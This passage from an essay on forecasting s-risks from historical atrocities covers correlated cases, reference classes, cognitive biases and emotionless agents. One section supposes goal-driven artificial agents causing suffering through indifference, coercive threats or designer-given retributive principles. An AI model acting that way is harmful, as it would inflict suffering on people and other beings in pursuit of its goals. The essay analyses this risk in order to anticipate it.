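Missing victims are harder to correct for, because there may be no record of them. OHCHR heard that North Korean officials regularly falsify documents to make deaths in detention look natural. Soviet camps kept deaths out of their statistics by releasing dying prisoners. A dataset's rules can also exclude victims. Harff's list leaves out Equatorial Guinea, where she had identified an episode in 1969–79, because the country had fewer than 500,000 people.

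Historians can reduce these errors by comparing accounts from people with different reasons to lie, such as a regime's secret files and its enemies' accusations. Anyone who uses the totals should check whether their conclusion holds for both the lowest and highest credible figures.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao are not three separate cases

The regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao were connected, so they are weaker evidence about what fanatical or malevolent rulers do than three independent cases would be. The First World War helped bring both the Bolsheviks and the Nazis to power, and Hitler won support partly by promising to destroy communism. Stalin's government armed and advised the Chinese communists, and Mao copied Soviet collective farming. Japan's invasion of China weakened Mao's main rivals. If war had not broken out in 1914, perhaps none of the three men would have ruled a country.

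Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If each pair of *n* cases has a correlation of *ρ*, together they contain about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases. Three dictators with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent cases, and ten atrocities with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7. Nobody knows the real correlation between dictators, but it is unlikely to be zero.

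How researchers group events matters too. If the fanaticism essay had counted the Second World War once instead of three times, its list would have eight events, six of them linked to fanaticism, before any replacements were added.

Harff checked for dependence between cases by keeping only the first genocide in each country, and her results hardly changed. This check addresses repeated genocides within a country, but not influence across borders. China and Cambodia would still count as separate cases, even though Mao's government supported the Khmer Rouge, who took the Great Leap Forward as a model.

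A stricter test would remove a whole group of related cases, such as every Marxist regime. The remaining cases would still show that fanatics can be extremely destructive, because neither the Nazis nor the Taiping rebels were Marxists. But the estimate that fanatics were responsible for 69% of deaths might change a lot. One idea that spreads can cause several atrocities in the same generation, so the cases are not independent, which makes such estimates less certain in both directions.

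### Which past cases are similar enough?

Forecasters often start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they draw a prediction. Suppose that one government eventually rules all of humanity and has no rivals. The chance that it will inflict extreme cruelty on many people looks very different depending on the comparison. The percentages here are invented:

| Reference class | What usually happened | Chance of extreme cruelty |
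|---|---|---|
| All human societies | No mass killing in most years | 2% |
| Empires | Massacres during conquest, then taxes and forced work | 20% |
| Totalitarian states | Mass imprisonment, and often mass killing | 80% |

The world government would be a human society and arguably an empire, and it might be totalitarian. A forecaster who gave the three classes weights of 50%, 30% and 20% would estimate the chance at 23%. Most of that comes from the totalitarian class, even though it has the smallest weight. The forecaster should therefore focus mainly on whether such a government would be totalitarian.

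Estimates from real data vary widely depending on which countries and what period they cover. About 1% of countries begin a mass killing in a typical year. Of the upheavals Harff studied, 28% led to genocide, and she puts the chance at 90% for a country in upheaval with all six of her risk factors. If a country's risk of mass killing stays at 1% a year, its chance of at least one over a century is 63%.

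A statistical model can choose the comparison more systematically. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* looks for countries that resemble those where a mass killing began within a year or two. The project's 2025–26 report, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, lists infant mortality, population and recent coup attempts among the inputs. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers in the next year. But a model fitted to past countries is little help with the far future, when a society might consist of digital minds, which would have no infant mortality, or live under a government without foreign rivals, which has never existed.

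When no reference class fits well, forecasters should try several and explain which causes they expect the future case to share with each. Even if they could perfectly estimate the chance of mass killing, they would not know the chance of an s-risk.

### Causes that need human emotions

Some causes of past cruelty would not apply to agents without human emotions. Fear of their comrades' contempt helped keep the men of Battalion 101 shooting, but an agent that never felt ashamed would not have that fear. An agent that felt neither distress nor relief could not learn to enjoy cruelty in the way Baumeister and Campbell propose.

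Other causes require only a goal. The employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model cares only about profit and uses force whenever it is cheap enough. An agent could also carry out a threat just to make its next one credible. Natural selection has no goal, yet it has produced enormous numbers of animals that suffer.

Retribution is harder to classify. People who punish are often angry, but Immanuel Kant argued that a society about to dissolve should first execute its last murderer, so that everyone gets what their deeds deserve. An agent could follow that principle without feeling anything, though it would have to get the principle from somewhere, perhaps from designers who believe in it.

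Emotions have restrained people as well. Some policemen at Józefów dropped out because shooting people horrified them. An agent without emotions would have no such reaction, so we can't assume it would be kinder than a human. The history of slavery and neglect is probably better evidence of how it might behave than the history of sadism, since indifference and a goal were often enough to cause suffering.

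### Overestimates and underestimates

Dramatic dangers are easy to remember, and people tend to think they are common. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed more than ten times as many. Survey evidence described in Insurance Journal (2016) suggests that investors make a similar mistake about stock market crashes. A torture chamber is easier to picture than a crowded chicken shed, so we may overestimate how much of the world's future suffering will be deliberate.

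Hindsight can also make atrocities seem more predictable than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and told different groups different endings. Each group tended to think its ending had been likely all along. SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy* warns that after a genocide it is hard to imagine how uncertain things were at the time. A reader who thinks the Holocaust was inevitable from 1933 may expect every government that persecutes a minority to commit genocide.

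Other biases lead people to underestimate future suffering. People tend to be too optimistic, and many would rather not think about extreme suffering. Working to prevent human extinction may also be more appealing than working to prevent s-risks, because it could save the people doing the work and their families. The victims of an s-risk would probably be distant and might be very unlike us.

Vinding, in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, suspects that an average German in 1900 would have thought atrocities on the scale of 1939–45 extremely unlikely. But we pick out Germany in 1900 because we know what happened later, which again selects on the outcome. Antisemitism was also widespread in France and Russia at the time. A low estimate for Germany could have been reasonable even if the risk for the world was high. If 50 countries each had an independent 1% chance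 of committing such an atrocity, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. People tend to underestimate such combined risks.

Vinding's other example of optimism is J. Howard Moore, who wrote in defence of animals and predicted in 1906 that the views in his book would one day become "Public Opinion and Law". But factory farming spread over the following decades.

The strongest reason to expect past atrocities to make us underestimate future suffering may be that a worse atrocity would have no precedent. Farnam Street's *Lucretius Problem* quotes Taleb on risk managers who treat the worst war or recession on record as the worst that could happen, even though each of those events was worse than anything on record when it occurred. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (2020) similarly argues that life can get better while the worst possible outcomes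 get worse, and that optimists who look only at what has happened will miss this.

Failed plans are one way to study what might have happened. In 1941 German officials planned to feed their army with Soviet grain and expected up to 30 million people to starve as a result. The occupation starved millions, but Germany had too few troops to cut off food to so many people, and then it lost the war. The death toll therefore understates what these officials were prepared to do. Plans can also mislead, because officials may boast or write what their superiors want to read.

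The same person can overestimate the share of future suffering that will be deliberate and underestimate the total, so it helps to estimate deliberate and incidental suffering separately. People who have chosen to work on s-risks also have a personal reason to think the danger is large, so they should ask sceptics to check their estimates. Forecasters can also test themselves by predicting next year's mass killings. Doing well would not prove that they were right about the far future, but someone who keeps predicting genocides that don't happen is probably too pessimistic about later centuries too.
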